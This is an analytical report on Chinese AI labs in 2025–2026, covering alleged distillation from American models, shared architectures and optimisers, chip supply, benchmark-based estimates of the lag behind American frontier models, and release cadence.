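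A better test would be whether a lab keeps improving after it loses access to American models. Kratsios predicted in April that companies that build on distilled abilities would find them less dependable as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, OpenAI began disrupting the campaign it links to Moonshot. Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which was clearly better than K3. This counts only somewhat against the prediction, since Moonshot may have kept the data it already had or found other models to distill.

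American companies refuse to sell help with writing exploits, so Z.ai and Moonshot can't have got many worked exploits from a public American model. Most of the training behind the jump in GLM-5.3's and K3.1 Pro's cyber skills must therefore have been their own, though the general coding ability underneath may still come partly from Claude or GPT outputs.

On balance, the evidence supports Toner's view. Several of these labs had strong base models before the alleged campaigns reached their full size, and Qwen3 came out months before the date the advisory gives for Alibaba's campaign. But training on American models' outputs could have contributed a lot to the coding agents of 2026, and nobody outside the labs can tell whether it gained them two months of progress or eight.

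Anthropic could narrow that range by training one copy of K2's base model on the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax, and another on the same amount of data generated by K2 itself, then testing both on held-out programming tasks. It presumably has records of many of those exchanges, and Moonshot has published K2's weights. A small difference in performance would suggest that Moonshot did not need Claude's outputs, while a large one would support the advisory.

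## How separate the labs' successes are

Seven developers have reached GLM-5.2's level, but not independently. American companies accuse most of them of training on the same American models, and the labs also read each other's papers, adopt each other's designs and rely on many of the same chips. If the seven succeeded for one shared reason, their results are weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can do than seven independent successes would be.

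### Who took what from whom

The labs usually credit their sources, so much of the borrowing is easy to trace.

| Method | Source | Taken up in | What the borrower changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert layout and latent attention | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | 50% more experts, half as many attention heads |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | GLM-5 | A third fewer heads, each of them larger |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5, LongCat-2.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro | LongCat-2.0 ranks blocks before tokens |
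| Muon optimiser | Keller Jordan and colleagues | Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 | Each lab stabilised it in its own way |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, extending Gated DeltaNet | GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai combined it with sparse attention |
| Wider residual path | DeepSeek | GLM-5.3-Flash | – |
| Group-average reinforcement learning | DeepSeek | Qwen3, GLM-5 | GLM-5 ignores tokens with unreliable probabilities |

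K2 is the closest to a copy of V3. *Kimi K2* describes its architecture as similar to V3's and compares the two line by line. Both have 61 layers, for example. Moonshot ran tests before departing from V3, and chose 64 attention heads instead of V3's 128. In small experiments, doubling the number of heads reduced the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, while on a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with 128 heads would need 83% more compute to run than one with 64.

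Z.ai's use of DeepSeek's sparse attention shows how much work a borrowed design can save. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens of training to convert a model from ordinary to sparse attention. According to *GLM-5*, Z.ai made the same conversion with 20 billion, about a fiftieth as many, and the converted model did at least as well as the original on three of four long-text tests. Z.ai had also tried other kinds of attention that need less computation, using a smaller model. On two retrieval tests with 128,000 tokens, the best of these scored six or seven points below ordinary attention.

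By 2026 labs were borrowing designs from one another. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describe a Z.ai model with 34 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers of DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention. The model also has DeepSeek's wider residual path, which carries the results of earlier layers to later ones. When Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, it replaced all 24 of K3's full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, as Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explain. Raschka also considers K3's compressed experts essentially the same as those in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the borrowing is not limited to Chinese labs.

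Some of the labs' design choices are less independent than they look. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both use about three linear-attention layers for every layer of another kind. Moonshot had published a smaller model with that ratio the year before, and Raschka calls Z.ai's pattern "Kimi Linear-style" after that model, although gmagazine reports that Z.ai and Alibaba arrived at the ratio independently.

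The labs have changed the reinforcement-learning methods more. Alibaba and Z.ai both started from DeepSeek's group-average method. Z.ai then added a rule for cases where the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model give a token different probabilities, a problem MiniMax had also met with M1. GLM-5's training ignores the token if the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. MiniMax replaced DeepSeek's limit on updates with CISPO.

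Alibaba was early to use another common technique, in which a teacher model corrects a student model's own answers token by token. Xiaomi later used it with several specialist teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same approach for DeepSeek's flagship, and third-party research notes on K3 describe it for Moonshot's flagship, with nine specialists. Alibaba doesn't seem to have invented the technique, since DeepSeek credits earlier work from outside these labs.

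The labs' training data differ more than their model designs. Moonshot had a language model rewrite mathematical documents as study notes for K2, while Z.ai filtered AI-written text out of the maths and science documents for GLM-5. Both labs produced strong models. Z.ai relied on American models at one point in post-training, when it chose practice problems that GLM-4.7 rarely solved but stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could.

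### How Muon spread

Muon, an optimiser that rescales updates so that no single direction dominates, began in the United States. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites a 2024 blog post by Keller Jordan and six co-authors as the source of Muon.

Moonshot adapted the Muon optimizer for large language models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), it added weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and carefully adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot used both changes to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and published the model. For K2, which is more than 60 times as large, it added QK-Clip to stop the attention logits from growing too large.

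Z.ai had a different problem in its trials with Muon. Latent attention scored 48.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 53.3 for a more conventional design. Muon was treating the weights of all the attention heads as one large matrix. Z.ai split the matrix so that each head got its own update, which raised the score to 51.8 and kept the logits stable without clipping.

Z.ai published this in February 2026. Five months later, Moonshot released K3, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists as using "Per-Head Muon". Moonshot may have taken the idea from Z.ai or developed it independently, but either way the two labs were working on the same problem with much the same tools.

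Many of the other methods came from DeepSeek, but it borrowed this one. Its V4 models use Muon with Moonshot's weight decay and a similar rescaling of updates. DeepSeek changed the calculation inside each update and left out QK-Clip, because V4's attention lets it normalise the queries and keys directly. DeepSeek is probably not the single cause of the other labs' success, since by 2026 it was also learning from labs that had used its methods.

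People also carry methods between labs when they change jobs. Luo Fuli, who led Xiaomi's work on MiMo-V2.6-Pro, previously worked at DeepSeek, and Yao Shunyu, who became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, came from OpenAI. These moves may link Xiaomi and Tencent to labs that were already strong, but they don't show how much either company gained.

### Chips for training and chips for serving

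Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks. Serving it, which means answering users' requests, can be spread over many smaller groups of chips. News reports often confuse the two, and a model that runs on Huawei chips may still have needed Nvidia chips for training.

| Developer | Chips for training | Chips for serving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Nvidia H800s for V3 | Nvidia and Huawei, both tested for V4 |
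| Moonshot AI | H800s for K2; newer Nvidia chips for K3, according to the US government | Nvidia, including capacity it sought in Europe |
| MiniMax | H800s for MiniMax-01 and M1 | Huawei, among others, for M4 |
| Z.ai | Huawei for GLM-5, according to one report | Seven Chinese makes for GLM-5 |
| Meituan | Chinese chips for LongCat-2.0, by its own account | The same |

The entry for Z.ai's training is doubtful. *GLM-5* says only that Z.ai adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, while TechBriefly says that Z.ai trained it entirely on Huawei chips. *GLM-5* also describes testing code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, during reinforcement learning. Such code normally needs Nvidia hardware, so Z.ai probably used some Nvidia chips, at least in post-training.

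Moonshot's chip supply is the best documented and the most disputed. The Next Web reports that Moonshot has 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800, through Alibaba, a direct competitor. A person familiar with the company said it also had access to newer Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. The person did not say whether Moonshot rented them, which is generally legal, or bought them, which is not. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports the US government's claim that Moonshot did both. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, far too few to account for K3.

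Any Chinese lab that can pay can rent computing power abroad. Hess (2026) notes in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law does not currently stop cloud companies from selling computing time to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to serve its models but also asked about training clusters.

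Labs that rent Nvidia chips abroad could all lose access at once. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story, based on three unnamed sources, about companies trying to reserve foreign capacity before Washington restricts it. Labs do have fallbacks. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and others have trained models on large numbers of linked desktop chips. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found a growing number of labs experimenting with Chinese chips for the earlier phases of training.

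Sharing the same chips is weak evidence that the labs' past successes were connected, since many companies had H800s and did not produce a model comparable to K2. The chips matter more for the future, because losing access to Nvidia hardware would slow most of these labs at the same time.

### What six related successes are worth

If six students solve a hard problem after reading the same worked solution, they have not shown that all six could have found the solution themselves, so their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

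Statisticians have a formula for a similar situation. Suppose *n* measurements have equal variance and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is that of a single measurement multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With *m* independent measurements, the multiplier would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that would be just as informative:

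*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The six developers other than DeepSeek count as about 1.7 independent cases (6 / 3.5) if the correlation between their successes is 0.5, and as 3 (6 / 2) if it is 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred labs would count as fewer than two.

This is only an illustration, because a lab's success isn't a measurement of a fixed quantity and the figures for *r* are invented. The right figure would also depend on the question. For whether Chinese labs in general could have invented V3's design, *r* should be high, because Moonshot and Z.ai had V3 to look at. For whether they can carry out a pretraining run on many trillions of tokens, it should be lower, because each had to do that itself. Some successes also came too early to be copies. Alibaba had a model of roughly V3's quality three months before V3, and Moonshot released K1.5 within days of R1.

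### A recipe that many teams can follow

The six students have also shown that the solution is easy to follow, so a seventh who reads it will probably manage too. Similarly, if many teams can build a near-frontier model from published methods, the ability is more widespread than if each team had needed its own breakthrough. Whether rivals worked out the methods themselves or read about them makes no difference to the theft argument.

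Teams outside China have used similar methods. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters and three linear-attention layers for each ordinary attention layer. Its developers used distillation to merge twelve specialist models into one. They report that it roughly equals DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a test of Korean office work, at less than a sixth of the size. That test suits a Korean model, so the result doesn't show that Solar Open 2 is near the frontier in general.

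*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a stronger example, from a team unrelated to Moonshot's K2. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and, in the developers' own comparison, came first or second among open-weight models on most agent and coding tests. It was well behind GLM-5.2 on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Published methods may therefore help a new team build good coding agents sooner than models that are good at scientific reasoning.

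American policy may have encouraged Chinese developers to share. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks, which are copies of a public project that programmers make to change it. Around major US policy events, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The timing is consistent with labs under the same pressure relying on each other's work, but it doesn't prove that export controls caused the rise.

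Labs that share a recipe can fail together. If each of six labs has a 30% chance of failing to produce a competitive model next year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.3⁶, or about one in 1,400. An added 10% chance of an event that stops all of them, such as a total loss of Nvidia chips, would raise that risk to just over 10%. Gul's claim that China has no single point of failure is right about companies but too strong about chips.

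If DeepSeek stopped publishing its methods, the other labs would lose less than they would have in 2025. They would still have its existing papers, along with new ones from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. Moonshot has also published the software it wrote to run K3's new attention mechanism and its practice environments for agents.

### Removing one lab at a time

If DeepSeek were an outlier, the best Chinese score would be much lower without it. That was arguably the case in December 2024, when Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in users' votes, a change that Lambert and Brand attribute to DeepSeek V3. The table shows how the best Chinese score changes at later dates when DeepSeek is left out, and then when the best remaining lab is left out as well. The first three rows use a single set of ECI scores from Epoch AI. The others use the Artificial Analysis index and cover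 only open-weight models. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each row uses one version of an index and the index changed between some of the later rows.

| Date | Index | Best Chinese score | Without DeepSeek | Without the next lab either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | ECI | 146.5 (DeepSeek) | 145.8 (Alibaba) | 145.6 (Moonshot) |
| End of February 2026 | ECI | 148.2 (Moonshot) | 148.2 | 146.6 (Z.ai) |
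| End of April 2026 | ECI | 151.6 (Moonshot) | 151.6 | 150.2 (Alibaba) |
| Late July 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.1 | 57.1 (Moonshot) | 57.1 | 51.1 (Z.ai) |
| End of August 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 60 (Moonshot, Z.ai) | 60 | 60 |
| Early November 2026 | Artificial Analysis 5 | 46 (Moonshot) | 46 | 32 (Z.ai) |

Without DeepSeek, the top Chinese open-weight score at the end of 2025 would have been less than one ECI point lower. That is under three weeks of progress at Moonshot's pace, which scaling01 estimated at 13.8 points a year. Without Moonshot, the top score in April would have been 1.4 points lower, or about five weeks of progress. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, so three labs were within two points of each other. Epoch AI's margins of error are several points wide, so the true order of the three could easily be different.

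The April row leaves out two models from that spring, MiniMax's M2.7 and DeepSeek's V4. If V4 had been included and had scored above Kimi K2.6, removing DeepSeek would have lowered the top score by the difference. That difference would probably be small, because *DeepSeek-V4* places the model level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public agent tests.

The United States depended slightly more on its best lab at that point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's list with 159.4, and the best score from another American lab was Google's 156.6. That gap of 2.7 points is nearly twice the Chinese one, though it too is within the margins of error.

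The labs have been less evenly matched since K3. In July, excluding Moonshot would have lowered the best open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis index by six points, and codepointer wrote that no other open-weight model was close. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits, the best open-weight score would have fallen from 32% to 24% without Moonshot, although *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a single benchmark leaves a wide margin of error.

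Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence drew the opposite lesson from K3, saying in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that Kimi's arrival shows the success of Zhipu (now Z.ai) "was not a one-off". He is right to count two labs, because GLM-5.2 and K3 came from different companies and different pretraining runs. His view gained further support in August, when Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came within two points of K3 and GLM-5.3 drew level with it.

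Moonshot pulled ahead again with K3.1 Pro, and this time removing it lowered the top score by 14 points, partly because the next-best model, GLM-5.3, was already more than two months old. MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December, about four weeks after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. M4 matched K3.1 Pro on a newer version of the index, but MiniMax has yet to publish M4's weights. In late 2026, Moonshot looked more like an outlier than DeepSeek did, but others caught up within weeks both times.

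By 2026, removing DeepSeek's scores from the table hardly lowers the best Chinese score. This doesn't show how good the other labs would be if DeepSeek had never existed, because their models also use its ideas. Without DeepSeek's published work, K2 and GLM-5 would have had different designs and might have come out later or done worse.

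## How many months behind the American frontier the models are

Every model that set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have come closer since. Estimates of how far behind they were in 2026 range from six weeks to eight months, largely because people use different tests and convert scores into time differently.

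### Turning a score into months

The backward-looking lag is the time since the best American models first reached the level the Chinese models are at now. The forward-looking lag is how long the Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. scaling01 notes that people usually mean the backward-looking lag, since the forward-looking one is a forecast.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, scored 55.7, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, scored 59.9. American models therefore passed K3's level some time between those two releases. K3's score is a third of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's, so linear interpolation gives an estimated lag of 45 days, or about 1.5 months.

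This method, called matching, relies on the scores and release dates of just two American models. The alternative is to fit one trend line to the American record scores and another to the Chinese ones, then measure the time between them, which puts K3 2.9 months behind. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they smooth out the irregular timing of releases, but admits that they also hide sudden acceleration, which could make K3 look further behind than it is.

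### Why harder tests show wider gaps

Averages of test scores are awkward to use for this, because the same difference in ability looks large on some tests and tiny on others. With θ for a model's ability and δ for a question's difficulty, CAISI's formula for the chance of success shows why:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 1. On easy questions with a difficulty of −1, they succeed 98% and 88% of the time, a gap of 10 points. On hard questions with a difficulty of 3, they succeed 50% and 12% of the time, a gap of 38 points. The stronger model's odds of success are 7.4 times the weaker one's in both cases. An index that averages an easy test and a hard one shows a gap of 24 points. If its makers replace the easy test with a second hard one, the gap grows to 38 points, though neither model has changed.

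Epoch AI builds the ECI in much the same way but also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI says results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general ability, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3 from the first available results. That put it just above GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February 2026, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. By matching, K3 was therefore about 5.3 months behind, and the trend lines gave 6.1. The same author, using the same method, found a lag of 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

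K3's strengths and weaknesses explain much of the difference. The Artificial Analysis index then consisted mostly of coding and agent tasks, at which K3 was very good, while K3's weakness at hard mathematics affects the ECI more. A formula by scaling01 that predicts a model's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score gave K3 158.3, almost three points higher than the ECI calculated from its actual results.

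The ECI figure is rough, though, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 table of scores, the frontier passed the lower value in December 2025 and the upper one in late April 2026, so K3's lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found the same contrast for open-weight models in general. On the headline Artificial Analysis index, their lag had been shrinking since summer 2024 and was on course to reach zero in December 2026. But across 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag had barely changed over the whole period and was just under five months.

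### Estimates from 2023 to late 2026

Besides Epoch AI, scaling01 and Dborin, CAISI (2026) and AISI have also published estimates. Two later estimates are in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, and Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The table lists the estimates in order of the newest Chinese or open-weight model each one covers.

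| Newest model | Estimate by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on the ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 16 benchmarks | 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026, on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
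| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, on 15 benchmarks | 6 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Open and closed models, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the ECI | 5.3 months |
| August 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, on a cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

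Most estimates for 2026 that combine several fields fall between four and eight months, and five or six is a reasonable middle value. The lag has probably shrunk since 2023. Epoch AI's average dropped from seven months to four, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares countries and the second compares open models with closed ones.

AISI has better evidence that the gap is narrowing, because it has tested both open and closed models itself since before 2025. Its main set has 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert, and each model gets five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six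 to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests.

The lag was greater on AISI's long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro's lag must have been more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer long attacks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

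Like all backward-looking lags, AISI's figures don't measure how much the frontier has advanced since the models being matched came out. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, so its lag would have been four months even if neither of those models had existed. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. Barry's figure of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3 is consistent with the gap widening again, although he used different tests.

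### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months (8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9).

Kimi K2.6 shows how this can happen. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier to 159.4, a lead of 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at 14 points a year. Matching gives only five months, because the first model to score at least 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, and matching leaves out the extra 1.9 points. They are worth 1.6 months, which is the whole difference between the two estimates.

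The frontier rises in jumps, and a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two successive American frontier models. Counting back to the first American model that was at least as good therefore tends to understate the lag, while counting back to the last one it beat overstates it. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

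The two methods diverge further when the frontier speeds up. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. Fable 5 had scored 160 in June, so the frontier had gained 14 points in five months, which would have taken a year at the old rate. K3's estimated 155.5 is 18.5 points below 174, or 16 months at the old rate. The matching method gives a lag of only eight or nine months for a model at K3's level in November, because American models had reached that level in February or March. Even this overstates the Chinese lag, since Moonshot had released the stronger K3.1 Pro in October. Comparisons over several months are also imprecise because Epoch AI recalculates the scale as new results arrive. GPT-5.2's score, for instance, went from 152.0 to 153.7 between two of Epoch AI's tables.

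### Developers' own tests and held-out tests

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's scores in per cent. The last column divides Opus 4.6's odds of success by V4 Pro's, so 1 means the two were equally good.

| Test | Public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6's advantage in odds |
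|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | No | 46 | 63 | 79 | 2.0 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | No | 44 | 60 | 78 | 1.9 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond, cyber | Yes | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixing | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 | 1.1 |
| FrontierScience, science | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 | 0.9 |

Opus 4.6's two largest leads are on the tests that DeepSeek could not have seen, which again may be a sign that DeepSeek trained towards public benchmarks. But Opus leads by almost as much on CTF-Archive Diamond, which is public, so V4 Pro may instead have been weaker at cyber work, abstract puzzles and long programming jobs than at science.

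Results from other Chinese labs are also mixed. GLM-5.2 was far behind on PortBench too, and so was Moonshot AI's K3 on FrontierMath. But K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work on large projects. K3's rating was 1,543 and Fable 5's was 1,574, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 54% of the time. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. It had launched only days before, and it scored 727 points higher than its predecessor, K2.6, even though the questions were private.

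Chinese models compare less well with the best American ones on a newer coding test, "sudo L7", reported on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Its 60 tasks test an engineer's judgement, such as spotting hidden risks or recognising that technically correct code is the wrong thing to ship. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and GPT-6 Astra 31.1%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 16.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 16.1%. If each model attempted each task three times, which would fit the percentages, K3.1 Pro succeeded 30 times out of 180 and Gemini 29. On this test, the American frontier consists of only Anthropic and OpenAI, and the best Chinese models were level with Google's and Meta's.

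Held-out tests tend to make Chinese models look further behind, by several months in V4 Pro's case. But K3's result on AA-Briefcase suggests that a test's subject matters at least as much as whether its questions are secret.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes the reaction to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In a popular thread, users called the evaluation "a hit piece" and objected to CAISI's choice of held-out benchmarks. Others posted examples of V4 Pro solving advanced academic problems at the level of the best models, and several developers said they had moved to DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash and noticed no loss of quality.

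CAISI's report answers part of this. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It gave all models the same token budgets and agent software, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running V4 Pro properly. The result doesn't depend on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and outsiders can't inspect, because V4 Pro was just as far behind on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which belong to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. The examples of academic problems don't contradict CAISI's findings, since V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions in CAISI's tests.

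Committing to the tests in advance doesn't show that the mix was sensible. CAISI gave five fields equal weight, but in the main set of results abstract reasoning and cyber had only one test each. V4 Pro did badly on both, so those two tests heavily influenced its overall score. Someone who wanted a model for science or mathematics would have good reason to weight the fields differently, and would get a much shorter lag.

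CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but a change of tests may explain a good part of the fall. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2, released two months after V4 Pro, with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Those matches would suggest that Chinese labs made four months of progress in two. However, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive Diamond, by seven points. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and added ExploitBench.

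### How K3.1 Pro went from three points behind to twelve

Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched on 23 October 2026. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind. The gap widened almost entirely between 23 and 27 October, when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index, so the change doesn't show that American labs pulled away over those six weeks.

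| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind it, though neither model changed. Multiplying the difference on each test by the test's weight in the index shows how much each test contributes to the gap to Opus 5.5.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
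|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 25 | 3.2 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 points |

These four tests make up half of the index and account for 11.6 points of the 12-point gap, so the two models were about level overall on the other half. Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode are new to the index, and the other two are harder or cleaned-up versions of older tests. FrontierCode measures whether the maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes, and its tasks are private. K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, slightly above the 65.7% Moonshot had reported.

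The December figures leave almost nothing to attribute to new American models, but they may be slightly out of date. EconoTimes also says that K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth overall, which was its position on the old version, so the gap in the EconoTimes article may not reflect Claude Fable 5.2 and the other November releases.

K3's score also changed with the versions, rising from 57 points in July to 60 in August, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that it was 44 by late October. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it, added two harder tests of office work, and given more weight to held-out questions to prevent gaming.

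Changing the tests this often can be justified. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all models on one fixed set is a mistake. As the formula shows, a test that is easy for both models hides most of the difference between them. Version 5 is probably the better guide to general ability, because its tests are harder and more of them are held out. But Artificial Analysis chose to give science a quarter of the weight, and a buyer who wants a coding agent may reasonably care more about Terminal-Bench.

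Some of the American lead also comes from spending more on each answer. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum effort setting and costs about $10 per task. At its lowest setting, it scores 35 and costs about $1. K3.1 Pro falls between the two, scoring 46 or 47 at $3.68 per task.

K3.1 Pro's 12-point gap on one Artificial Analysis index could correspond to a delay of only about three months. The company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track ability over time on one continuous scale, and EconoTimes links Raschka's figure of 93 days to that index.

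### Which dates to count from

All these estimates use public release dates, but labs have their models before then. Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. scaling01 suggests that American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, which could add another month to the real lag. Chinese labs must also have their models before release, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays affects the real lag, and outsiders rarely know either delay.

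For anyone who needs the weights, the lag lasts until they are published. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model and K3.1 Pro's 12 days after. When version 5 of the index came out, K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public, and the best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. Eight days later, the best downloadable model scored 46.

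## What the pace of releases implies for catching up and for stolen weights

Since November 2025, Moonshot has released a new flagship every 82 to 99 days. The other main Chinese labs have been less regular, but most averaged around three months between releases in 2026. The table lists releases of each lab's strongest general model and clear upgrades to it.

| Developer | Flagships in 2025 | Average interval | Flagships in 2026 | Average interval |
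|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 | 74 days | 4 | 91 days |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 79 days | 2 | 111 days |
| MiniMax | 3 | About 140 days | 4 | 98 days |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | About 145 days | 4 | 90 days |
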